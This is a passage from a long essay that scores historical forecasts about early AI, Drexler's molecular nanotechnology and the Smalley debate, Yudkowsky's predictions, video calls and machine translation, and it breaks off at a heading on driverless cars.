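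In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, in the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years, but no such machine existed when that range ended in 2004. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good also proposed an association to deal with the dangers of these machines.

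Good was much better at predicting the method. In his 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks, although they run on digital chips and do not copy the brain closely.

Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was vaguer about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. He died in 2016, before any machine had done so. In his textbook *Computation* (1967), he predicted more confidently that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened by 1997. Machines of that year could play excellent chess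 but could not hold an ordinary conversation or reliably recognise everyday objects.

### Two quotations that need correcting

In 1960 Simon claimed that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers often quote this claim but usually leave out what came next, that he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in several kinds of work. People would still do the tasks at which machines were relatively least productive. Similarly, a manager who types faster than her secretary may still do better to leave the typing to him, because her time is worth more elsewhere.

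In an essay that looked ahead to 1985, Simon thought people would keep jobs that involved moving around rough environments, solving unfamiliar problems or dealing with others face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, concludes that the essay's predictions held up remarkably well. They look less secure now that AI systems write software and draft reports, since Simon counted solving unfamiliar problems as a human strength.

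Simon distinguished what machines would be able to do from what employers would find worth automating. The context changes the meaning of his forecast for jobs, but his famous sentence was about technical capability, and it was wrong. In 1980 no machine could do most of the work of a cleaner or a lawyer at any price.

The second quotation is probably not genuine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described the robot rolling from room to room in search of a block, but Raphael said the team never demonstrated anything for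 Darrach because they were changing computers at the time. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Minsky's later account of his views is not fully reliable either. In an interview published in 1997, he said he had believed in "realism" and cited McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, or McCarthy saying anything like it before 1977. Minsky's optimistic statements from 1967 are better evidence of his views than either the *Life* article or his memory.

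Some researchers were more cautious in print. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily important thinking on their own until 1980. He expected people and computers to work closely together for about 15 years before then, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

### Why fast progress seemed likely

The early programs were impressive. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw built the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs of theorems in logic. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared its current position with its goal, looked for a step that would reduce the difference, and set smaller goals along the way. "Allen Newell", a chapter in *This Could Be Important*, reports that the two programs seemed to confirm an old belief that reasoning was the highest part of human intelligence.

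Other programs played a fair game of checkers or distinguished the letter O from the letter A. One found a neat proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, by showing that the triangle matches its mirror image. In Good's view, some such proofs were better than the programmers would have produced.

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s, was a simple artificial neural network that learned from examples to classify patterns. It adjusted the strength of its connections when it made a mistake, so its programmers did not have to write down what distinguished one pattern from another.

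Many researchers also believed that chess was close to the core of human intellect, so a program that played great chess would reveal principles they could apply to everything else. Critics could have pointed to brilliant chess players who were otherwise unexceptional, and to brilliant people who played badly. Deep Blue eventually disproved the idea. It won mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess.

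These researchers judged a task's difficulty by how hard people find it. Computers could already do calculations that required great skill from a person, so it seemed natural that they would soon do what any child can. But recognising a face or understanding a sentence takes an enormous amount of processing, which people do without noticing. Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody had recognised this pattern in 1955, although philosophers had long warned that the mind was complicated.

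### What the early methods could not do

Simon and Newell knew that a computer could not solve hard problems by trying every possibility. The number of possibilities multiplies with each step, which researchers call the combinatorial explosion. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves in each position, the number of sequences grows like this:

- One move by each side: 30² = 900
- Two moves by each side: 30⁴ = 810,000
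- Four moves by each side: 30⁸ ≈ 656 billion

A computer that examined 1,000 sequences of moves a second would need about 21 years to examine 656 billion. Programs can safely ignore many moves, and in the best case the standard method for doing this reduces the number of sequences to about 1.6 million, which would take 27 minutes. But even then, looking one more move ahead for each side multiplies the work by 30.

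Simon and Newell used heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a program's search towards promising steps. Heuristics worked well on small, tidy problems but much less well on large ones, where it was often unclear which rule to use. Newell spent much of his later career on the limitations and inflexibility of these early programs, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997).

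Early programs also lacked common sense. Darrach quotes Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, as saying that teaching a computer nursery rhymes took a page of instructions just to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, "she didn't have it for lunch". The article is unreliable, but the example illustrates a real problem. People understand the line because they know about pets, meals and nursery rhymes, and nobody knew how to give a computer all the ordinary knowledge it might need.

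Perceptrons did not need hand-written rules, but the simplest ones had a mathematical limit. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights *a* and *b*, adds the results, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold *t*. To answer yes when exactly one input is 1, it would have to meet four conditions:

- Both inputs 0, answer no: 0 ≤ *t*
- Only the first input 1, answer yes: *a* > *t*
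- Only the second input 1, answer yes: *b* > *t*
- Both inputs 1, answer no: *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

The two middle conditions imply that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition. So no amount of training can teach this perceptron the task. A network with an extra layer can do it, but researchers had no widely used way to train one until the 1980s. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book of proofs about the limits of simple networks, and funding for research on them nearly disappeared soon after.

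Computers were also slow and had little memory. The IBM 701, which Rochester had helped design, had about nine kilobytes of memory, and a 2015 smartphone was almost three million times faster than the IBM 704. Shannon wrote in 1963 that simulated networks had a few thousand nerve cells at best, compared with the roughly ten billion then attributed to the brain. An optimist therefore had to assume that the brain wasted most of its capacity. Minsky came close to assuming this in 1961, when he said it was possible, though he doubted it, that a 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas.

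Researchers in the 1960s lacked the training methods and huge collections of text that modern language models depend on, so faster computers alone would not have been enough. But hardware probably mattered more than the early critics realised. Neural networks became far more capable once researchers could make them much larger.

### Shannon, Pierce and Dreyfus

The optimists did not persuade everyone. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, the research director of Bell Labs, that his picture of computers was too static. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that computers would eventually read handwriting faster than people, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

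Shannon was a more surprising skeptic, since he had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop. He argued that a computer can imitate a process only if someone can describe it exactly, which nobody could do for the brain. In 1963 he expected the next 10 or 20 years to bring remarkable advances in heuristic programming but no spectacular results from neural networks. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off. These were good forecasts. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications included no prediction of when machines would match people, so the famous forecasts may misrepresent what researchers generally believed.

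The best-known critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing. His paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), described a pattern in which early success led to grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too, and that good chess programs were still far away. The obstacles he identified were that human language is full of ambiguity, that people rely heavily on context, and that they recognise objects through processes they are not aware of. Armstrong and colleagues find these predictions impressive because Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons.

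Dreyfus underestimated digital computers. He thought they might already be close to the limit of what they could do. He wrote that researchers could do "nothing directly" towards building intelligent machines and that progress would eventually require machines that were not digital. In 1967 the program Mac Hack beat him at chess. Digital computers later beat the best chess players, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of wordplay, and learned to translate most ordinary text well. They now handle much of the ambiguity and context that Dreyfus considered difficult.

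Dreyfus made a sound argument about the existing methods, which relied on hand-written rules, but he extended it without good grounds to methods nobody had invented. Muehlhauser reads him as criticizing only the rule-based programs, not systems that learn from data as modern ones do, and notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the day. That reading fits much of the paper, but it doesn't explain why Dreyfus thought the future lay with machines that were not digital.

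Readers in 1965 would have struggled to tell that Dreyfus deserved more attention than other critics. The librarian Mortimer Taube, for example, had published a book against AI in 1961 that relied on a theorem about the limits of formal logic but did not explain why the same limits would not apply to the brain. Muehlhauser thinks he would have come to share Shannon's and Pierce's views after more than 40 hours of study, though he concedes that he cannot read Dreyfus without hindsight.

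### The 1972 survey and the first AI winter

In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Donald Michie published the results the next year:

| Expected time from 1972 | Dates implied | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
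| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. Computers had not reached the general ability of an adult by 1992 or by 2022, so more than half the respondents were too optimistic. The largest group was right that it would take more than 50 years, but that prediction was easier because it had no end date. The survey did not measure respondents' confidence, so it can't show whether they were well calibrated. Many specialists were much more cautious than Simon or Minsky had been, although by 1972 they had seen the ten-year forecasts fail.

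In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the government's Science Research Council. He concluded that the field had not produced the major results its researchers had promised, and he blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion. The government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency also reduced its AI funding around this time, partly because Congress had told it to fund work with a clear military purpose.

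Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts ran out in 1967, well before these cuts, so lack of money cannot excuse them as it might some of the fusion forecasts. Minsky's forecast had longer to run, and better funding might have helped, but computers would still have been far too weak for the methods that eventually worked.

Many histories date the first AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest, from about 1973, but other accounts differ. The textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call the period from 1966 to 1973 "a dose of reality" and begin it with a critical American report on machine translation. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, considered 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept total funding up. Danny Hillis remembered "explosive growth" at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and doubts only a few years later.

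These accounts mostly concern different kinds of work. British university research and work on neural networks did collapse, but companies and governments kept paying for programs with practical uses. The term "winter" probably fits general machine intelligence better than the whole field. Muehlhauser reports that a search found only three forecasts of human-level AI published by individuals between 1971 and 1992.

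Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" later, at a panel discussion in 1984. Companies were then investing heavily in expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. Drew McDermott, who chaired the panel, worried that expectations were again too high and urged his colleagues to prevent a winter by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

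## Molecular nanotechnology and the first writers on existential risk

K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation* in 1986, while he was a research affiliate at the MIT laboratory that Minsky had helped to found. He predicted molecule-sized machines that would build almost anything with atomic precision, and expected them to greatly extend human life and open the solar system to settlement. Nobody has built such a machine. Some of the first people to warn that AI could wipe out humanity had feared that nanotechnology would do so first, and critics now cite that fear against them.

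### Chemistry by position

Chemists usually dissolve their ingredients and let heat knock the molecules together at random. Drexler proposed a method he called mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would instead hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the object being built. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) shows one of Drexler's designs for adding carbon. The tool pushes a reactive carbon group into a strained bond on the workpiece, twists 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds still holding the group to the tool, and pulls away to break the other.

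*Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, a page from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes how the idea developed. In a 1981 paper, he proposed positioning molecules mechanically. In 1986 he gave the name "assembler" to a device that could bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes him as saying that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist.

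*Nanosystems* (1992), based on Drexler's doctoral thesis, described the physics of a factory that would fit on a desk. Computers would control it, conveyors would carry molecular parts, and arms of various sizes would join small parts into larger ones. Drexler expected it to be very productive because small machines can repeat their motions quickly. If an arm is a million times shorter and its tip moves at the same speed, it can make a million times as many strokes per second.

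These were designs on paper and on computers. In the 1993 *Wired* article *Nanotech*, Platt reported that Drexler and his colleague Ralph Merkle were designing a robot arm of about four million atoms, but they had no tools to build it.

### How fast a replicator could double

An assembler that could build anything of its own complexity could build another assembler. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler calculated how long this would take, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints the calculation. He estimated that a complete replicator, with its arms and a simple computer, would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and he allowed a billion to be safe. If it placed a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as bacteria take in good conditions.

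Each copy then makes copies, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, which gives:

- 10 hours, 36 doublings: about 69 billion replicators, still too light to feel in the hand
- 18 hours, 66 doublings: about 1.5 tonnes
- 38 hours, 138 doublings: more than the mass of the Earth

The last line is arithmetic rather than a forecast, because replicators in a bottle of chemicals would stop when the chemicals ran out, and those in the middle of a growing mass would run short of material and energy long before that. Drexler worried instead about a replicator that could feed on living things. The Foresight Institute quotes his warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo.

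The calculation depends heavily on the assumed speed. At one atom per second, placing a billion atoms would take 32 years. Copying also requires extreme accuracy, because a machine that misplaced one atom in a million would put a thousand mistakes into each copy. Drexler proposed designing systems that keep working when some parts fail.

Drexler later dropped free-living replicators from his plans. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports on a paper in which he argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need them. A factory, like a machine shop, can make the parts of another without being able to survive outdoors. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for Times Higher Education, he called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction", though he still thought advanced nanotechnology raised serious concerns.

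### The argument with Smalley

Drexler's most prominent scientific critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. *Engines of Creation* had first interested him in nanotechnology. In a September 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive. The subtitle, which Drexler cites in an open letter, read "The simple answer is never."

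Smalley made two objections. He argued that a machine has to control every atom near the reaction site to control a reaction, so it needs many fingers. The fingers are made of atoms, so they are too fat to fit into such a small space. They are also too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not detach.

In the open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three other letters, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours, so the machines would not need to grip each atom separately. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the structures that build proteins.

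Smalley accepted the example but thought it supported his own argument. Enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, he wrote, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water, and biology makes no steel, copper or silicon crystals. If Drexler had a chemistry as selective as an enzyme's that worked without water, Smalley wanted to hear about it.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Controlling the position of the reactants would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules apart. The factories could press the right molecules together repeatedly at the best angle, and neighbouring groups of atoms could do some of what a solvent does. He cited the calculations in *Nanosystems* and said they had survived a decade of scrutiny.

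Smalley was unconvinced. He wrote that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will get a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the right one requires many atoms to move in a coordinated way. He suspected that the list of reactions that would work reliably was "a very, very short list". He ended by accusing Drexler and his supporters of frightening children, saying that nearly half of the student essays he had recently read for a school visit assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible.

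Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Enzymes show that molecular machines can do precise chemistry, and Smalley did not defend his original objection as it applied to enzyme-like machines. Smalley's claim about water was also too strong. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote in June 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse it, though he was not a neutral judge of his critics' support.

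The objection about the short list of reactions was much more serious. A calculation can show that one reaction should work, but a factory needs many reliable reactions and tools to carry them out. Drexler could not point to a working example. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that nobody had sustained a scientific case against his work, but this is weak support because most chemists had not tried to make one. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who pioneered molecular self-assembly, told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for most of these ideas had, if anything, fallen as real expertise grew.

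### The 2006 verdict

Congress had asked for an expert review, which the National Research Council published as *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, but that few experiments had tested the key ideas and the proposed machines could be built only with tools that did not yet exist. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict what range of reactions such systems would eventually carry out, or their error rates, speed or efficiency. It recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory to experimental demonstrations.

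The committee also described experiments that contradict the strongest reading of Smalley's view. In 2000 a team used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can sense and move single atoms, to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Other teams removed selected hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and put single phosphorus atoms in chosen places. These experiments show that a machine can do some chemistry by controlling the position of atoms and molecules, but they were slow and difficult, and many similar ones worked only at extremely low temperatures.

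They refuted the claim that positional chemistry is impossible in principle. Nobody showed that an assembler was impossible, but nobody built one or demonstrated most of the steps towards it. Cold fusion failed differently, because experimenters looked for an effect that should already have been there and did not find it.

### What laboratories can build in 2026

The National Research Council calculated that if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving every five years, factories would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, or around 2046. Chipmakers were then producing wires 90 nanometres wide. Four more halvings would have brought them to about 6 nanometres by 2026, but the narrowest wires on leading chips are still roughly 10 to 12 nanometres wide. Progress has been fast, but behind the trend. (Names such as "2-nanometre" for the latest manufacturing processes no longer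 describe the size of any part.)

Work with biological molecules has come further. In 2003 Drexler suggested starting with molecules that assemble themselves in liquid, using them to gain some control over position, and then building better tools with that control. Researchers have made good progress with the first step. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that do not exist in nature, and laboratories now routinely use AI programs to design new ones. Other researchers fold DNA into planned shapes. In 2018 a group in Munich built a DNA arm about 25 nanometres long and turned it with electric fields.

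This work supports part of each man's case. Drexler was right that people could learn to design molecular machinery, and in 1981 he had proposed engineered proteins as a route. But the proteins and DNA devices mostly work in water, as Smalley said they would have to, and they make far fewer kinds of products than Drexler described. By late 2026 nobody had reported a general-purpose assembler or a desktop nanofactory.

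### How the word changed its meaning

"Nanotechnology" had rival meanings even before large-scale public funding was available. Whole Earth Review (1990) found that a Cornell laboratory director used the word to mean making very small devices with chip-making techniques, while an MIT chemist used it to mean synthetic organic chemistry. Drexler used it to mean self-replicating robots that handle matter atom by atom.

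The United States set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate federal research. Most of that research concerned materials and devices with useful properties at very small scales. *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (Keiper, 2003) wrote that scientists were now using "nanotechnology" to name two distinct fields. Drexler began to call his own goal "molecular manufacturing". The New Atlantis claimed that lawmakers still thought they were paying for his vision when they were funding more modest work, which came to be mocked with the example of stain-resistant trousers.

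The Foresight Institute says that Smalley, a leading spokesman for the initiative, attacked assemblers because he feared that public alarm would threaten the initiative's funding. Smalley voiced this worry openly. His motive helps explain why Drexler's programme got little money, though it has no bearing on whether Smalley was right about the chemistry. J. Storrs Hall, who also blames bad policy for the lack of flying cars, gives a similar account. In a message to readers of a Foresight site, he argued that people who expected to get the same results by a shorter route had attacked the idea of atomically precise machines that build other machines.

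A lack of funding may excuse some missed dates, as with fusion. The excuse is weaker here because Drexler's supporters had not built a small working version that they could have scaled up with more money.

### Nanotechnology as an existential risk

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the dangers to a wide audience with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". World Wide Words' *Grey goo* recounts his fear that self-replicating machines could get out of control and turn the living world into grey goo. Joy urged scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

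Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper that defined an existential risk as one that could end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He discussed both badly programmed superintelligence and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. In an informal survey at a conference in Oxford in 2008, participants ranked nanotechnology weapons beside AI as a possible cause of human extinction. They had chosen to attend a meeting about global catastrophes, so the survey shows what worried this small community but is weak evidence of what scientists in general believed.

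Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known writers on the danger of AI, originally wanted to build it quickly as a defence against nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He proposed creating a self-improving AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, before nanotechnological weapons could destroy humanity. He also proposed a new institute, which he and others founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

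The 2010 date in the plan was a deadline, and Yudkowsky allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly. He was more definite in another essay from the same period, which Garfinkel (2022) quotes in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*. In it, he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and reported that Drexler's rough figure was 2013.

Yudkowsky knew of a trend line for the smallest objects people could manipulate, which reached atomic size in about 2035. He set it aside because microscopes could already position single atoms. In hindsight, the trend line was a much better guide than the microscopes. Moving one atom is much easier than placing a million a second without mistakes, and chip factories still work at larger scales.

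### Scoring the forecasts

Few of the forecasts are specific enough to score.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Drexler, as Yudkowsky reported | Nanotechnology in about 2013 | Wrong |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | Nanotechnology by 2010 | Wrong |
| 2001 | Smalley | Drexler's robots will never arrive | Right so far |
| 2003 | Kurzweil | Useful molecular assembly by the 2020s | Not yet |
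| 2006 | National Research Council | Atomic-scale chipmaking in about 40 years, if the trend continued | Behind the trend |

Kurzweil made the 2003 forecast in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*. If "by the 2020s" means any time in that decade, he has until the end of 2029. Smalley has the best record in the table, but his forecast of "never" can never be confirmed, and he based it partly on an argument about fingers that did not apply to Drexler's designs.

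None of these forecasts includes a probability, but Boys Who Cried AI, an unsigned online archive of failed predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as giving molecular nanotechnology, in 1999, a more than 70 percent chance of arriving between 2003 and 2015. If the quotation is genuine, his Brier score is at least 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50 percent.

The public funding came with another projection. In a later preface to *Engines of Creation*, Drexler recalls that government and industry expected a trillion-dollar nanotechnology market within ten years. Whether that came true depends mostly on what counts as nanotechnology. Almost every modern computer chip has parts smaller than 100 nanometres, so a broad definition could include most of the electronics industry.

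Some experts avoided dates. *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, an early assessment by Nelson and Shipbaugh for RAND, concluded that much basic and applied research was needed before anyone could realistically judge whether many of the ideas were viable. The National Research Council reached much the same conclusion years later.

### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

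Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, posted his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2022, shortly after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that readers should not give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than they would give the estimate of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time. His first example was the nanotechnology forecast, which he thought closely resembled Yudkowsky's later AI forecast. In both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon cause human extinction.

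Garfinkel's second example was a 2001 forecast that Yudkowsky's small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, "probably around 2008 or 2010". He also criticised Yudkowsky for apparently never having taken these misses into account in public. Yudkowsky had disavowed his pre-2003 work, but Garfinkel remembered him mostly discussing why he had been slow to see the danger of AI.

Garfinkel admitted that he had chosen unfavourable examples, that a complete list would look better, and that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast. One commenter objected that the title promised a balanced analysis while the post listed only failures. The post also drew complaints about the age of its examples. The defence was that forecasts about major technologies take a long time to resolve, so only old ones can be clearly judged right or wrong. This is a fair reason to use old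 forecasts, but it doesn't justify leaving out the successful ones.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who made the most substantial reply, agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident. But he argued that anyone who opens up a new subject will make some bad predictions, and that people with cleaner records often have them because they never said anything bold. Ngo also pointed out that many people in effective altruism had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, which he considered better evidence than Garfinkel's list. Garfinkel answered that a person can be unusually good at finding important ideas without being unusually good at assigning them probabilities.

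They also disagreed about how much the exact probabilities matter. Ngo imagined that Yudkowsky was 90 percent confident in the claims behind his research while everyone else gave them 10 percent. A donor who halved Yudkowsky's confidence and gave him 30 percent of the weight would get 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 21 percent. This is about twice the others' figure, and Ngo thought a factor of two rarely changes grant decisions in such an uncertain field.

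Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that the differences could be much larger. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99 percent likely to kill everyone, but in more than half of futures if the chance is below 50 percent. Shah is right that a donor choosing between AI and biosecurity needs to know which figure is closer, and the donor can't determine that from a writer's skill at finding new ideas alone.

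The nanotechnology forecast is reasonable evidence that Yudkowsky was overconfident about dates when he was young. It is much weaker evidence about his later judgement, and weaker still about other people who worry about AI, many of whom never made such a forecast. Drexler later worked on AI risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*. There has also been no test of whether nanotechnology would have been as dangerous as these writers feared, because the machines never arrived. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

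## Technologies that arrived decades after the first forecasts

Drexler's assemblers have missed every date set for them so far, but a technology that misses its forecast dates may still arrive. Video calls, machine translation, driverless cars and chess computers all missed their first dates by decades and now work. Messenger RNA vaccines came into use 30 years after the first experiments in animals.

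The lag is the number of years between a technology's predicted arrival and its actual arrival. It is hard to measure because "arrived" can mean the first working machine, the first paying customer or ordinary daily use. A reasonable rule is to count from the latest date the forecaster allowed to the year when the public could readily use the technology.

### Video calls

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and opened public booths in three cities. A three-minute call cost $16 to $27. An office version went on sale in Pittsburgh in July 1970. Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future* promised "a profound effect on communications". AT&T predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*.

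A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 Picturephones. By July 1974 it had five, and the country had only hundreds of subscribers, mostly in Chicago (BizTech, 2017). AT&T gave up on the service later in the decade.

The lack of cheap transmission held back video telephony. Each set needed three pairs of wires instead of one, with an amplifier every mile. Over longer distances, AT&T planned to send the picture digitally, which would have taken up the capacity of nearly 100 voice calls. A Pittsburgh subscriber paid $160 a month and had almost nobody to call. A network of 33 sets allows 528 possible pairs of callers, but a network of five allows only ten. The high price kept the number of subscribers down, which made the service even less useful.

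The internet removed both problems. By the 2000s many households already paid for a fast connection and owned a computer that worked with a cheap camera, and software could compress video well. Skype added free video calls in 2006, about 20 years after AT&T had expected three million subscribers. Knight (2020), in *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago*, dates mainstream use to smartphones, with the iPhone 4 of 2010 as an early success, which would make the lag about 25 years.

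AT&T could have known that the Picturephone lacked customers, because it knew what the wiring cost and the public booths had already done badly. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* quotes Michael Noll, a former Bell Labs researcher, as saying that once top management commits to a product, "market research will be distorted" to show only the good news. In 1992 AT&T tried again with a $1,500 videophone. According to Flashbak, an AT&T executive announced that the time, price and technology were right, but the company dropped the product by 1994.

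Video calling eventually succeeded in a different form from the one AT&T had planned. The Picturephone was a separate device on AT&T's network, designed mainly for business. It had a small mirror that let the caller show a document lying on the desk, according to Digital Trends. Most people now make video calls with free software on a device they bought for other reasons, and many of the calls are to relatives.

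### Machine translation

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM used a computer in New York to translate several dozen Russian sentences into English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains that the system had only 250 words and six grammar rules. The rules covered simple operations, such as swapping two words, adding or dropping a word, or choosing between two translations by looking at a neighbouring word.

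Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" electronic translation in important fields of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". He was more careful than many people who retell the story, and said that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get out an English one. But according to Hutchins, he also estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. This assumed that a vocabulary 80 times as large would need only about 17 times as many rules, but in practice the exceptions multiplied.

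The team could have discovered the translation system's limits sooner by testing it on sentences the programmers had not seen, which would have taken little effort. According to Asia Times, the favourable choice of test sentences created illusions about the system's power. A 1954 newspaper report reprinted by Hutchins (1994) said the researchers had picked Russian because it was difficult, and believed that a system able to translate it could handle anything.

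In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible at all. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toys. A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel could not see how a machine would ever have all the knowledge of this kind it would need.

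The American government then asked a committee, known as ALPAC, to review the field. John Pierce of Bell Labs, the early skeptic of AI, chaired it. The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and had "no immediate or predictable prospect" of becoming useful. Most American funding for machine translation soon ended.

Progress resumed when researchers stopped writing the rules by hand. In the late 1980s an IBM group gave a computer the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, the program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

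P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

The first term is the probability that someone would write that English sentence, which the program estimated from word sequences in English text. The second is the probability of the French sentence given the English one, which it estimated from the paired sentences. A word-for-word translation might score well on the second term but badly on the first, because it isn't natural English. Google launched a free statistical service in 2006 and began replacing it in 2016 with neural networks, which take account of the whole sentence. Current chatbots have little trouble interpreting "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example.

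Dostert could not have known that translation would need millions of paired sentences and far faster computers. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested the basic idea in 1949, that translation might resemble code-breaking, but nobody could have tried it properly with the machines of 1954.

The lag depends heavily on how good a translation has to be. Counting from 1959, the end of Dostert's range:

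- Crude translations of Russian papers for the US Air Force, mid-1960s: about 5 years
- Canadian weather bulletins, 1977: 18 years
- Free but often comically bad translations on the web, 1997: 38 years
- Google's statistical service, 2006: 47 years
- Google's neural service, 2016: 57 years

Dostert spoke of "important functional areas", so he might have claimed the Air Force's translations as a success, but ALPAC had seen translations of that quality and was not impressed.

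### Driverless cars

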